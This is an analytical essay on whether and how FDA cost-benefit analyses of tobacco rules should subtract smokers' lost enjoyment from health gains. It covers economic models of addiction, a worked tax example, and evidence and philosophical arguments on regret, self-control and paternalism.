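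Both sides attacked the figure. A coalition of health organisations, including the American Heart Association, called any offset "wholly improper and inappropriate". Robert Maness, an economist writing on behalf of the tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Commonwealth Brands, called the method "arbitrary and without any empirical support". Frank Chaloupka, an economist who favours strict tobacco control, proposed a ceiling of 10% but did not justify that number either. Kip Viscusi, writing on behalf of the same three companies, argued that smokers know the health risks and may overestimate them, which would suggest that they have weighed the risks and still want to smoke. Viscusi disclosed that tobacco companies had paid him for the comment, and said that the industry had not funded his published research.

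In the final analysis of June 2011, the FDA replaced the single figure with a range from 10% to 93%. For every $100 of better health, smokers might be $90 better off, or only $7. The agency also tried to avoid the offset altogether by using what smokers will pay for programmes that help them quit. A smoker who would pay $500 presumably thinks that quitting is worth at least that much to her, after allowing for whatever she will miss. The net benefits calculated this way were lower than the FDA's upper estimate of the rule's costs, so the choice of method could decide whether the rule was worth having. A weakness of this method is that if smokers give too little weight to their future health when they buy cigarettes, they will probably do the same when they decide what to pay for help in quitting.

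Tobacco companies sued over the warnings, arguing that the labels violated their right to free speech and that the FDA had overstated the benefits. In August 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for the companies because the agency had not shown that the labels would reduce smoking. The court therefore had no reason to consider how much of the health gain to subtract for lost enjoyment.

### The 70% offset of 2014

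In April 2014 the FDA proposed to extend its authority to e-cigarettes, cigars and other tobacco products, this time with an offset for lost enjoyment of between 67% and 84%. Reuters brought the practice to wider notice, explaining that with a 70% offset, if preventing someone from smoking gave them a longer and better life worth $100,000, the FDA would count only $30,000. John Graham, who under George W. Bush had run the White House office that reviews such analyses, told Reuters that he could not recall a specific case from his tenure in which lost enjoyment had played a significant part. An FDA spokeswoman said that the proposal's benefits would exceed its costs even with the offset, and that the industry had not pressed for the offset.

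Graham added that regulators had occasionally counted lost pleasure when they considered banning a product, but had not deducted it from the benefits. This makes no difference to the net benefit, since adding $70,000 to the costs has the same effect as subtracting $70,000 from the benefits. But if the deduction is a fixed percentage, the estimated loss of enjoyment depends on how dangerous smoking is. If doctors discovered that smoking was twice as dangerous as they had thought, the estimated health gain from quitting and the estimated loss of enjoyment would both double, even though smoking was no more enjoyable than before.

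Two FDA economists, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty, had just defended large offsets in the journal *Health Economics*, together with Elizabeth Ashley of the White House Office of Management and Budget. Nardinelli headed the staff who wrote the e-cigarette analysis. According to *More problems on the horizon for cost-benefit analyses at the FDA* (Glantz, 2014), their offsets ranged from 67% to 99%, and they suggested using the same approach for other harmful products, such as those that cause obesity. The three complained that people outside economics read that ordinary demand curves can mislead when a product is addictive, and conclude that demand should not count at all. That complaint is fair, because a distorted measure may still contain information, but it does not show that the enjoyment is worth two thirds of the health gain. The right offset depends on how distorted the measure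 is.

### The case for no offset

Chaloupka, Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued in a 2015 commentary that the FDA should leave lost pleasure out of its analyses. They argued that smoking is not a rational choice, since most smokers started young and most regret it. Gruber had already told Reuters that the FDA's use of his research to support the 70% figure was "really a misapplication of my work". Warner said economists should never apply consumer surplus to an addictive product.

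Their facts give good reason to think that smokers benefit less from smoking than their purchases suggest, but do not show that the benefit is zero. A man who regrets starting at fifteen may still enjoy a cigarette after dinner, and he loses that enjoyment if a new rule leads him to quit.

Song, Brown and Glantz (2014), in *Comment on the Inappropriate Application of a Consumer Surplus Discount*, raise a more general objection. To calculate consumer surplus, economists have to assume that people can rank their options consistently on one scale, such as money. Song and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this with smoking, because the price of cigarettes, illness, early death and social consequences are separate considerations. They cite experiments in which people valued a treatment to prevent cancer more than a day's holiday in Bermuda when they compared the two in terms of life expectancy,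 but valued the holiday more when they had to put a price on each.

If this objection succeeds, however, it also undermines the value assigned to the health gains. Regulators value longer lives mainly by asking what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If people cannot put a consistent price on their health, their willingness to pay supports the $100,000 benefit no better than the $70,000 deduction. Song and colleagues could answer that health is worth protecting whatever people would pay for it, and many philosophers would agree. But anyone who says this has stopped measuring benefits by willingness to pay and needs another way to compare a longer life with an enjoyable one.

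### Informed smokers as a benchmark

Other economists have tried to measure the loss by finding smokers whose choices are easier to trust. Cutler, Jessup and colleagues developed one such method for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Amber Jessup worked for the department, and their colleague Martha Starr worked for the FDA. The team tried two benchmark groups. The first was smokers who do not meet the criteria for nicotine dependence. The second was smokers aged 30 to 45 with four-year college degrees, who had started when the dangers were well known and whose education should have helped them judge those dangers. The team used these smokers' demand for cigarettes to value what other smokers would lose.

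Suppose, with invented numbers, that dependent smokers buy twenty cigarettes a day, while otherwise similar smokers in the benchmark group buy only five at the same price. The benchmark smokers evidently think a sixth cigarette is not worth its price. Under this method, the sixth to the twentieth are not worth their price to the dependent smokers either, even though they buy them.

Cutler and colleagues also distinguish between groups that a single percentage would combine. A smoker who quits goes through withdrawal and may miss cigarettes afterwards, but saves money. Someone who never starts also saves money and, they argue, gives up nothing, because they never acquire the taste. A smoker who continues loses nothing from the information in a warning, but a tax leaves her worse off because she pays more. They found that when withdrawal is the main loss, it is small compared with the health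 gain. Even for people who keep missing cigarettes, the loss is 20% to 25% of that gain.

These figures are reliable only if graduates are a good benchmark for other smokers. Graduates may be more patient, or have more money and a wider choice of pleasures. A poorly paid night worker may enjoy a cigarette more than a lawyer of the same age does, in which case the method would undervalue what the night worker loses. The method could also overvalue lost enjoyment, since some of the graduates probably started by accident in their teens and would now prefer to quit.

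Other estimates vary even more. The FDA's January 2025 analysis, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, reviews them. Using a related version of the benchmark method, Cutler's team estimated an offset of about 5% for the whole population under most regulations. Lawrence Jin and three other economists calculated that lost enjoyment had offset 94% of the health benefits of past anti-smoking policies, but would offset only about 33% of the benefits of a hypothetical future package. The federal housing department used a range of 5% to 33% when it banned smoking in public housing.

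### Why the health gain is the wrong place to start

Levy and colleagues, whose work the National Institutes of Health funded, disagree with both camps. They think lost enjoyment must count, and that economists should ask directly how much better or worse off the smoker is, considering both her health and her enjoyment. They consider it a mistake to start with the health gain and then deduct an amount for lost enjoyment.

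A fully informed and rational smoker has already subtracted the expected harm from what she is willing to pay, so the change in consumer surplus measures the full effect on her welfare. If a tax makes her smoke less, it makes her worse off, because she could have smoked less before and chose not to. A warning would not change her behaviour, since she already knows the information in it.

Many smokers are not like this. They may misjudge how hard it will be to quit or care too little about their future health. Levy and colleagues would measure the policy's effect on these smokers' welfare using the demand the smokers would have if they were informed and rational. They take the framework from Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein, who had applied it mainly to environmental regulation. Its advantage is that an economist who knows the size of people's errors can calculate the effect of a tax without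 knowing what causes the errors.

### A model of biased demand

Levy and colleagues start from the equation

d = v − b

where v is experienced utility, or how much good an action really does someone, and d is decision utility, or how much they value it when they choose. The gap between the two, b, is the bias. A person takes the action if d is greater than its price, p.

The minus sign can be confusing, because they introduce the equation with the example of quitting, while their graphs show the demand for cigarettes. A smoker who undervalues quitting does it too rarely, so for quitting the bias lowers d. But to undervalue giving up a pack by $5 is the same as to overvalue smoking it by $5. When the choice is whether to buy a pack, the bias therefore raises demand, and the equation becomes

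d = v + b

Here v is what the pack is worth to the smoker, counting both her enjoyment and the damage to her health. If b is $5, she is willing to pay $5 more than v.

Now suppose the government taxes each pack by t dollars. To keep the calculation short, Levy and colleagues assume that demand is linear, so each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by the same number of packs, m. They also assume that supply is flat, so sellers will supply any quantity at the same price, p, and pass the whole tax on to buyers. The effect on welfare follows in four steps.

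1. Before the tax, smokers buy every pack for which v + b is at least p. The least valuable pack they buy is really worth only p − b.
2. After the tax, v + b must be at least p + t, so they stop buying packs worth between p − b and p − b + t. There are mt of these.
3. Each of these packs cost p. Buying them therefore brought a net benefit of between −b and t − b, which averages t/2 − b.
4. Giving up a pack has the opposite effect, an average gain of b − t/2. Multiplying by the number of packs gives the total change in welfare:

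W = mt(b − t/2) = 0.5mt(2b − t)

W does not include the tax smokers pay on the packs they still buy, because their loss is offset by an equal gain to the government.

If each pack does s dollars' worth of damage to the smoker's health, the health gain is much simpler:

H = smt

The bias affects W but not H. A small tax on biased smokers raises welfare because it stops them from buying packs that are worth less to them than they cost. The health gain keeps growing as the tax rises, but the welfare gain is greatest when the tax equals the bias. A higher tax also stops purchases that were worth making, and if it is more than twice the bias, smokers are worse off than they would be with no tax.

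In their own formula for the health gain, Levy and colleagues write b where this one has s. The two are equal if, for example, smokers ignore the damage to their health completely and make no other mistake. The offset is then t/2b. It is close to zero for a very small tax, 50% when the tax equals the bias, and 100% when the tax is twice the bias. So even if economists agreed about how biased smokers are, no single percentage would be right for every policy. Keeping s separate gives a more general formula for the offset:

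1 − W/H = 1 − (2b − t)/2s

### A worked example

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $6 and does $10 worth of damage to the smoker's health. The government adds a $5 tax to each pack, and each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by 1 million packs. Smokers then buy 5 million fewer packs, for a health gain of $50 million. The change in smokers' welfare depends on b.

| Bias per pack | True worth of the packs given up | Health gain | Change in welfare | Implied offset |
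|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6 to $11 | $50 million | −$12.5 million | 125% |
| $5 | $1 to $6 | $50 million | +$12.5 million | 75% |
| $10 | −$4 to $1 | $50 million | +$37.5 million | 25% |

If smokers have no bias, they already take the $10 of damage into account. The packs they give up were worth $8.50 to them on average and cost $6, so they lose $2.50 per pack. If the bias is $5, the same packs were worth only $3.50 on average, so smokers gain $2.50 for each one they give up. If the bias is $10, smokers ignore the damage entirely. The average pack they give up did them $1.50 of net harm on top of its $6 price, so they gain $7.50.

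Even these last smokers lose some real enjoyment. Not counting the damage, the packs they gave up were worth $8.50 on average, $2.50 more than they cost. Over 5 million packs, that comes to $12.5 million, a quarter of the health gain. The offset is the enjoyment lost minus the money saved, so it can be fairly small even when people enjoy smoking a lot.

In this example, the zero offset that Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner argue for implies a bias of $12.50, which is more than the entire damage to health. Smokers would have to overvalue the experience of smoking as well as ignore its dangers. That is possible with an addictive drug, as in Parfit's example. The offsets of 67% to 99% that Ashley, Nardinelli and Lavaty defended imply a bias of between about $5.80 and $2.60. Their smokers would be making a real mistake, but would still be taking a good part of the $10 of damage into account.

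An official who knew only that the tax would improve health by $50 million could not tell which row of the table applied. The tax makes smokers better off overall if their bias is more than $2.50 a pack, and worse off if it is less.

### What the model leaves out

Levy and colleagues deliberately leave out harm to other people, because the FDA already counts it separately and nobody disputes that it should. Including this harm can easily change whether a policy is worthwhile. In the example, a tax on completely unbiased smokers costs them $2.50 for each pack they give up. If each pack also did $3 worth of harm to people who breathed the smoke, the tax would be worthwhile on balance, but because it helped those people, not the smokers. The model also excludes the influence smokers have on one another, such as the encouragement a smoker may get from seeing friends quit.

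It also gives every smoker the same bias. Suppose instead that half the demand comes from smokers with no bias and half from smokers with a bias of $10. The tax makes the unbiased half $6.25 million worse off and the other half $18.75 million better off. The net gain is still $12.5 million, the same as if everyone had a bias of $5, but now the government is making some people worse off to protect others from their own mistakes. An economist who looks only at the total will approve of the tax, but someone who objects to paternalism may not, especially if the government could have left the unbiased smokers alone.

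The simple graphs cover a single period, although a cigarette smoked today affects how much the smoker will want one next year. They also show demand as a straight line. Levy and colleagues calculate that if demand instead follows the kind of curve many empirical studies assume, straight-line estimates may overstate the effects on welfare by about a third.

A tax reduces sales whatever the cause of smokers' bias, and even if they have none, whereas a warning helps only if information can correct their mistakes. Levy and colleagues think that most smokers already know the main risks but may underestimate how hard it is to quit. A warning can also frighten people into believing that smoking is more dangerous than it is. They would then give up some cigarettes that were worth smoking, as they would under an excessive tax.

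The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows b. Levy and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate it, though they concede that none is easy: observing how people respond when something removes the bias, asking them about their well-being, comparing them with a benchmark group, or assuming a particular psychological mechanism and testing a range of values. No empirical test yet clearly distinguishes fully rational smokers from partly rational ones. The FDA's economists add that smokers might respond more strongly to price if they were not addicted. The unbiased demand curve would then have a different slope, and shifting the existing curve down by a fixed amount, as the model does, would give the wrong answer.

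### The FDA's analyses since 2016

The FDA has stopped using a percentage offset. When it published the final e-cigarette rule in May 2016, it put no figure on the benefits. Instead, it calculated how large they would have to be to justify the costs, so it didn't need an offset.

The FDA took the same approach in its March 2020 rule requiring graphic warnings. According to the congressional auditor GAO, the agency had concluded that it could not quantify the benefits. *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements (Final Rule)* (2020) estimates the costs at about $1.6 billion, at a 3% discount rate, and calculates that the benefits would match them if the information on each pack were worth about one cent. This is a low threshold, and it makes the case for warnings depend on the value of being informed, which even a smoker with no intention of quitting might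 appreciate. But it leaves open whether the pictures would make the cigarettes people still smoke less enjoyable, and whether that should count against the warnings.

When the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes in 2022, it estimated the health benefits, so it could not avoid the question in the same way. In *Tobacco Product Standard For Menthol in Cigarettes*, its economists declined to estimate the size or direction of any change in smokers' enjoyment. They suggested that some menthol smokers might like another product just as much, and have stayed with menthol only because they started with it. They also argued that no reasonable estimate could affect the result. They valued preventing deaths from second-hand smoke alone at $467.8 billion, a figure that does not depend on smokers' enjoyment, against total costs of $6.8 billion. Matthay, Pravosud and colleagues (2022) agreed on both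 points in *FDA was correct in not quantifying consumer surplus in its analysis*. They work at the University of California, San Francisco, where Glantz had been one of the offset's main critics.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed to limit the nicotine in cigarettes and some other tobacco products to a level that would make them barely addictive, if at all. This time its economists put a price on part of what smokers would lose. They expected 4.3 million people to give up tobacco entirely in the first year, and assumed that about 65% of them would have withdrawal symptoms lasting up to 30 days. They had no direct measure of how bad withdrawal is, so they used the loss in quality of life that people with anxiety disorders report, and valued a day in full health at about $1,700. The total came to $1.4 billion, or roughly $325 for each person who quits. They estimated a similar cost for the time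 smokers would spend looking for other products. They gave no figure for the pleasure of smoking, or for cravings that return years later.

The economists again argued that lost enjoyment could not change the outcome. On their central estimates, the benefits over forty years come to $30.6 trillion, including about $1.7 trillion from fewer deaths due to second-hand smoke. The costs are about $58 billion, although one footnote puts them at only $1.58 billion. Their argument holds for every offset in the studies they review. Even if lost enjoyment cancelled 99% of smokers' own health gains, the remaining 1% and the benefits to other people would far exceed the costs. The costs would exceed the benefits only if the offset were more than about 106%, which means smokers would lose more than they gained. But in the textbook model, informed and rational smokers do lose more than they gain, and in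 the worked example their offset was 125%. The FDA's confidence therefore depends not only on the size of the health gains but also on its view that most smokers are not informed and rational, for which it has a good deal of evidence.

The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, opposed the nicotine limit on other grounds. In its *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA's Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025), the office recommended that the FDA withdraw the limit because it would harm tobacco farmers, manufacturers and shops. The limit was still a proposal that December, according to a briefing by the Center for the Assessment of Tobacco Regulations (CAsToR, 2025), a research group that supports it. The FDA's economists expect that someone will eventually find a usable way to measure lost enjoyment. They say researchers must first answer several questions,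 including whether people who quit smoking miss it only during withdrawal or for the rest of their lives.

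## Smokers who want to quit: when buying is weak evidence of enjoyment

VanFrank and colleagues (2024) found in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that 68% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had succeeded. The others kept buying cigarettes, and whether their purchases show that smoking does them any good depends on why they buy. Economists have proposed several explanations, which imply different sizes for the bias in Levy and colleagues' formula and therefore different effects of a tax on smokers.

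### Addiction as a rational plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan. They admit that addiction looks like the opposite of rational behaviour.

In their model, how well off a smoker is at any moment depends on how much she smokes (c), what else she buys, and a stock of past smoking (S). In the simplest case, the stock grows with each cigarette and fades at a steady rate, f:

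change in S = c − fS

A larger stock of past smoking makes the smoker worse off, because her health suffers and each cigarette satisfies her less than it used to. But it also increases the difference one more cigarette makes to her, compared with going without. Knowing this, she smokes a cigarette only if it is worth at least its shop price plus the value of the later harm it will do by adding to the stock.

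Smoking today leads her to smoke more in future if

(r + 2f)A > B

where r is the rate at which she discounts the future, A is how much past smoking adds to the value of one more cigarette, and B is how steeply the extra harm rises as the stock grows. People who care little about the future have a high r, so they are more likely to become addicted. If A is large enough, moderate smoking is unstable: above a certain stock the habit grows, and below it the habit dwindles to nothing. This is how a short period of stress can leave someone with a lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up heroin or drink in Vietnam.

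Becker and Murphy do not assume that addicts are happy. People often become addicted because of a divorce, a death or the loss of a job, but Becker and Murphy think they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the drug. On this view, buying is good evidence of benefit even when the buyer is miserable. A tax makes her worse off, and the government's only reason to impose one is to benefit other people. Gruber points out in *Smoking's 'Internalities'* that the best cigarette tax might then be lower than the one Americans were paying in 1995.

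Becker and Murphy compare smokers who want to quit with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They take a smoker who says she wants to quit to mean that she will do so once she finds a way to make the long-term gain outweigh the short-term misery. She may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and they see each failure as an experiment that did not work.

This could be true of some smokers. But the model does not easily explain why they regret having started, because the people in it foresee everything. Later economists changed the model to allow for regret, and Levy and colleagues describe two attempts. Orphanides and Zervos (1995) assume that people do not know how easily they will become addicted and can find out only by smoking. Someone who wrongly thinks she is at low risk may take a reasonable gamble and be hooked before she discovers her mistake. Suranovic, Goldfarb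 and Leonard (1999) assume instead that smokers consider only the present, and that quitting is painful. Some of them become trapped, because quitting would hurt too much even though they would be better off not smoking. A tax could make these people better off by keeping them out of the trap.

### Giving too little weight to the future

Economists had tested Becker and Murphy's theory by asking whether people smoke less this year when the price will rise next year. Someone who expects to smoke less later has less reason to keep up the habit now. But smokers could seldom have known about a price rise that far ahead. Of 160 changes to state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislators had passed only eight a full year in advance. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, looked instead at the period between the passing of a tax and its taking effect. They used American birth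 certificates, which from 1989 recorded how much the mother smoked and covered about 4 million births a year. Women smoked less once a tax increase had passed, even before it made cigarettes more expensive.

So smokers do look ahead. But the result does not show that they stick to their plans, and Gruber and Köszegi built a model of smokers who don't. If U₀ is how well off a person is now and U₁, U₂ and so on are how well off she will be in later periods, she chooses as if the total were

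U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which makes each period count a little less than the one before. The extra factor β is less than 1 and reduces the weight of every period except the present.

Suppose that a cigarette gives a woman 10 units of pleasure now and does 11 units of harm to her health later, with β at 0.9 and δ at 1. When the moment comes, she compares 10 with 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, and smokes. A month earlier, both the pleasure and the harm were in the future, so she compared 9 with 9.9 and resolved not to. By her own long-term standards, the cigarette leaves her one unit worse off, though she still gets the 10 units of pleasure. If the harm were only 8 units, she would also smoke, and would be right to. Her purchase is therefore reasonable evidence that she enjoys cigarettes but weaker evidence that the enjoyment is worth the harm.

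Some smokers seem to know that they have this problem. They bet friends that they will quit, or announce that they are quitting so that smoking will be embarrassing. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A smoker who followed her plans would have no reason to make smoking more unpleasant, though she might use something that made quitting easier.

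Other smokers don't expect quitting to be so hard. In figures that Gruber and Köszegi cite, 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who had expected to quit were about as likely to still be smoking (74%) as the ones who had expected to continue (72%). Adult smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months on average, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy could call these attempts experiments too, but Gruber and Köszegi think it implausible that smokers learn so slowly.

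A tax can help smokers who give too little weight to the future. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that each pack takes $30.45 worth of life expectancy from a smoker, based on an average loss of 6.1 years, each worth about $99,000. With β at 0.9, she ignores about $3 of this when she buys. The best tax is lower than that because a smoker who knows her weakness already smokes a little less to protect herself from later temptation. Their estimates of the best tax ranged from 33 cents to $2.89 a pack, depending mainly on how fast the habit fades. They ruled out the lowest because smokers in their data adjusted to new prices too quickly to fit it, and settled on at least a dollar a pack, on top of any tax for harm to other people. American cigarette taxes averaged 65 cents a pack at the time. In a later article on who bears the burden of cigarette taxes, they add that the standard analysis fails for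 these smokers because a tax also affects their self-control.

Gruber and Köszegi judge whether a smoker is better off by her long-term preferences, the ones she would vote on if the tax were to begin tomorrow. One can object that it is not obvious she knows her own good better when making plans in the morning than when she wants a cigarette in the evening. They have a partial answer. A small tax stops her only from smoking cigarettes that are barely worth it to her even in the evening, so she loses almost nothing then and gains from smoking less on later evenings. She can therefore favour the tax at both times. This answer works less well for a large tax, or for a ninety-year-old smoker, who has fewer later evenings in which to benefit.

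They also admit that they have not proved their theory, because it makes nearly the same predictions about prices as Becker and Murphy's. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, but few of these experiments were about smoking.

### Smoking by mistake

Bernheim and Rangel (2004) suggest in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* that addicts often use a drug by mistake. Experience with the drug makes a person sensitive to cues, such as the smell of smoke or a bar where she used to smoke, and these cues can trigger use that she would not otherwise choose. Addicts know this and try to manage it. Levy and colleagues say the model has two modes of decision, a "cold" mode in which people choose rationally and a "hot" mode in which cues can sway them. Bernheim and Rangel judge how well off people are by what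 they would choose in the cold mode.

A woman who has avoided cigarettes for a month might smoke four at a wedding. If cues at the wedding made her smoke, her buying the cigarettes is no evidence that they were good for her, though she may still have liked all four.

The effect of a tax is harder to predict here than in the other two models. If price doesn't influence her in the hot mode, she pays the tax and smokes anyway. But price may influence what she does in the cold mode, such as whether she carries cigarettes or goes to the bar. According to Levy and colleagues, a tax can make these smokers better off, but only under further assumptions about how they consume. Removing the cues, for instance by keeping cigarettes out of sight in shops, seems more direct.

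### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have also found reasons to think that people can want something strongly without enjoying it much. *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), by Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, distinguishes liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from wanting, the pull towards it that cues can trigger. It proposes that drugs make the brain's system for wanting, which depends on dopamine, more and more sensitive, but do not change the system for liking in the same way. An addict may therefore want a drug more each year while liking it no more, or less.

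Most of the evidence comes from animals. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and Berridge used this as a measure of liking. After researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped feeding themselves. But when someone put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. Electrically stimulating part of the brain made rats eat much more, but they showed no more sign of liking their food than before.

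If human smokers are similar, the strength of a craving and the price a smoker will pay are both poor measures of enjoyment, because they reflect how much she wants to smoke. This matters most to a hedonist, who counts only the liking. The simplest desire theory implies that satisfying a stronger craving benefits the smoker more, as with Parfit's drug. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, however, wanting can grow while liking stays the same, so a heavy smoker may crave her first cigarette of the day and also enjoy it.

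### Relief from withdrawal

Smokers often say that cigarettes calm them. The psychologist Andy Parrott argued in *Does cigarette smoking cause stress?* (1999) that smokers are mostly relieving tension caused by a lack of nicotine. He pointed out that adult smokers report slightly more stress than non-smokers, that teenagers report more stress as they become regular smokers, and that people become less stressed after they quit. If smoking were a good treatment for stress, one would expect the opposite.

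Suppose, with invented numbers, that a non-smoker's mood stays at 5 all day. A dependent smoker's mood is 5 after each cigarette, sinks to 3 over the next hour or two, and returns to 5 when she smokes another. She can truthfully say that every cigarette makes her feel better, and she might pay a lot for it. But her average mood is about 4, a point below the non-smoker's, so the habit lowers her mood overall even though each cigarette lifts it.

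Whether relief from withdrawal counts as a benefit depends on the alternative. If a smoker would otherwise spend the next hour in withdrawal, a cigarette benefits her, and taking it away does her real but temporary harm. Compared with never having smoked, she gains nothing from it. Eating also relieves a need and is no less worthwhile for that, but people get hungry regardless of whether they have eaten before, whereas she needs nicotine because she has smoked.

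This fits the view of Cutler and colleagues that people who never start lose nothing, and that adults who quit lose little when withdrawal is their main loss. However, Grill and Voigt (2015), in *The case for banning cigarettes*, accept that quitting might burden some people in their eighties or nineties more than it would benefit them.

But relief from withdrawal doesn't fully explain smoking, because people smoke before they are dependent, and some smoke for years without becoming dependent. Grill and Voigt quote a medical review according to which nicotine gives pleasure, reduces anxiety and improves concentration and reaction time. Some of this may be relief in dependent smokers, since withdrawal makes people anxious and distracted, but smokers who aren't dependent have no withdrawal to relieve.

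### Regret, taxes and mood

Most smokers wish they had never started, which one would not expect if the benefits of smoking outweighed its drawbacks for them. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong, Hammond and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started.

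This is strong evidence that smoking disappoints smokers, but it has limits as evidence about enjoyment. The question was about starting, and people who regret starting may still enjoy smoking. The survey also covered only current smokers, so it left out anyone who smoked happily for five years at university and then quit without trouble. If smoking is a gamble of the kind that Orphanides and Zervos describe, the survey covered mainly people who had lost. Even so, a figure of 90% is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers knew from the start what they were getting into.

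In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan matched changes in cigarette taxes to American and Canadian surveys that asked people how happy they were. They used characteristics such as age, education and income to predict how likely each person was to smoke, then compared likely smokers with everyone else. Comparing smokers before and after a tax would have left out anyone who quit. In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to other people where taxes rose.

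In Becker and Murphy's model, a cigarette tax can only make a smoker worse off, so it should not make likely smokers happier. The finding that it did fits Gruber and Köszegi's model well. But the likely smokers included people who had never smoked, and some may have been happier because their spouse had quit.

*Smoking bans, cigarette prices and life satisfaction* (Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer, 2015) used a similar method on European data but reached a different result. It covered 40 countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, and found that higher cigarette prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. Bans on smoking in public places had little effect on most people, but they made smokers who wanted to quit more satisfied. Bernheim and Rangel's model would predict this, since a ban removes cues and a higher price does not. Together, the two studies give good reason to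 believe that some smokers welcome help with self-control, but it remains unclear whether a tax provides it.

*Smoking cessation for improving mental health* (Taylor, Lindson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 102 studies with more than 169,000 participants. Over at least six weeks, anxiety and depression fell more among people who quit than among people who kept smoking. The difference was about 0.3 of a standard deviation for each, which is modest but large enough to notice. These measures already allow for whatever enjoyment the quitters lost, so a former smoker may miss the cigarette after dinner and still feel better overall.

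Most of these studies compared people who had quit with people who had not, so quitting may not have caused all of the difference. Someone whose life is getting better for other reasons may find it easier to give up cigarettes. But if smoking greatly improved people's mood, we would expect quitters to feel worse after six weeks, and on average they felt better.

### Goodin on consent and second-order preferences

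In *No Smoking* (1989), the philosopher Robert Goodin used facts like these to argue that governments may regulate smoking strictly because smokers have not really consented to the risks. He thought that to be well enough informed, a person must know the statistics and also appreciate them in an emotionally genuine way. He also argued that continuing to smoke does not amount to consent if the addiction is so strong that someone with normal self-control would give in to it. Many smokers also became addicted before they were old enough to consent.

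Grill and Voigt, who favour a ban on cigarettes for other reasons, think that Goodin overstates his case. Hardly any twenty-year-old can feel what it would be like to have emphysema at sixty, but few people can feel in advance what it will be like to have children either, and nobody concludes that the state may take that decision away from them. Goodin says that 95% of smokers become addicted before the age of 21, but such figures usually come from asking people when they first smoked. In British surveys of when people began smoking regularly, between 55% and 66% had started before they were 18. In one study, almost 40% of daily smokers did not meet the criteria for nicotine dependence, though some had individual symptoms, such as difficulty going without cigarettes.

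Even if Goodin is right about consent, smokers may still get something from smoking. Consent affects whether other people may interfere, but a person can enjoy something she did not freely choose. Grill and Voigt similarly argue that harm can be bad for someone who fully accepted the risk. A person who gives a kidney to a relative takes the risk knowingly, but becoming ill is still bad for her.

Goodin's other argument, from 1991, is that a policy is not offensively paternalistic if it overrides only preferences that people wish they did not have. Many smokers want to smoke but wish they didn't want to, and this wish is called a second-order preference because it is about another preference. Goodin took smokers' many failed attempts to quit as a sign that most of them have this wish.

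Grill and Voigt answer that people also have preferences about policy. A smoker may wish she did not want cigarettes and also want the government to leave her alone. In surveys from several countries, only about 25% to 38% of smokers supported a ban on sales within about ten years, far fewer than wanted to quit.

Using second-order preferences to dismiss enjoyment has a further problem, which is that a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes without objecting to the pleasure they give her. If she would be glad to want them were they cheap and harmless, her present wish is about cancer and money. She thinks smoking is bad on balance, but not worthless. If she would still rather not want them, perhaps because she hates feeling controlled by a habit, then she objects to more than the illness. Even then, her wish may not settle what is good for her. Someone who grew up in a very strict religious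 community might wish he didn't enjoy music, and few people would conclude that he gets nothing from it.

People can also wish that a product did not exist for reasons unrelated to addiction. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for four weeks. If other students kept their accounts, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if other students would leave too, they were on average willing to pay to make that happen, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Much of the $59 was therefore compensation for being left out while everyone else stayed, so it overstates how much good TikTok did its users. The students could have had perfect self-control and judgment and still answered this way, since each had a good reason to stay as long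 as the others did. Something similar may be true of smoking in places where most people's friends smoke.

### Whether smoking has compensating benefits

Sarah Conly goes further than Goodin. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that the state should often choose for them. She thinks smokers want to be healthy and have money for other things, but spend too much on a habit that will probably damage their health "without bestowing compensating benefits". She discusses pleasure, but mainly the pleasure addicted smokers get from relieving withdrawal.

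The evidence on relief and regret supports Conly's view of many heavy smokers. But Grill and Voigt think she too quickly dismisses the pleasure of smokers who are not addicted. They may like the taste, the buzz or the relaxation, and some enjoy the company or the air of romantic nonchalance. Everybody also has the biases Conly describes. These biases show that a person can fail to get what she wants, but not that any particular smoker has failed.

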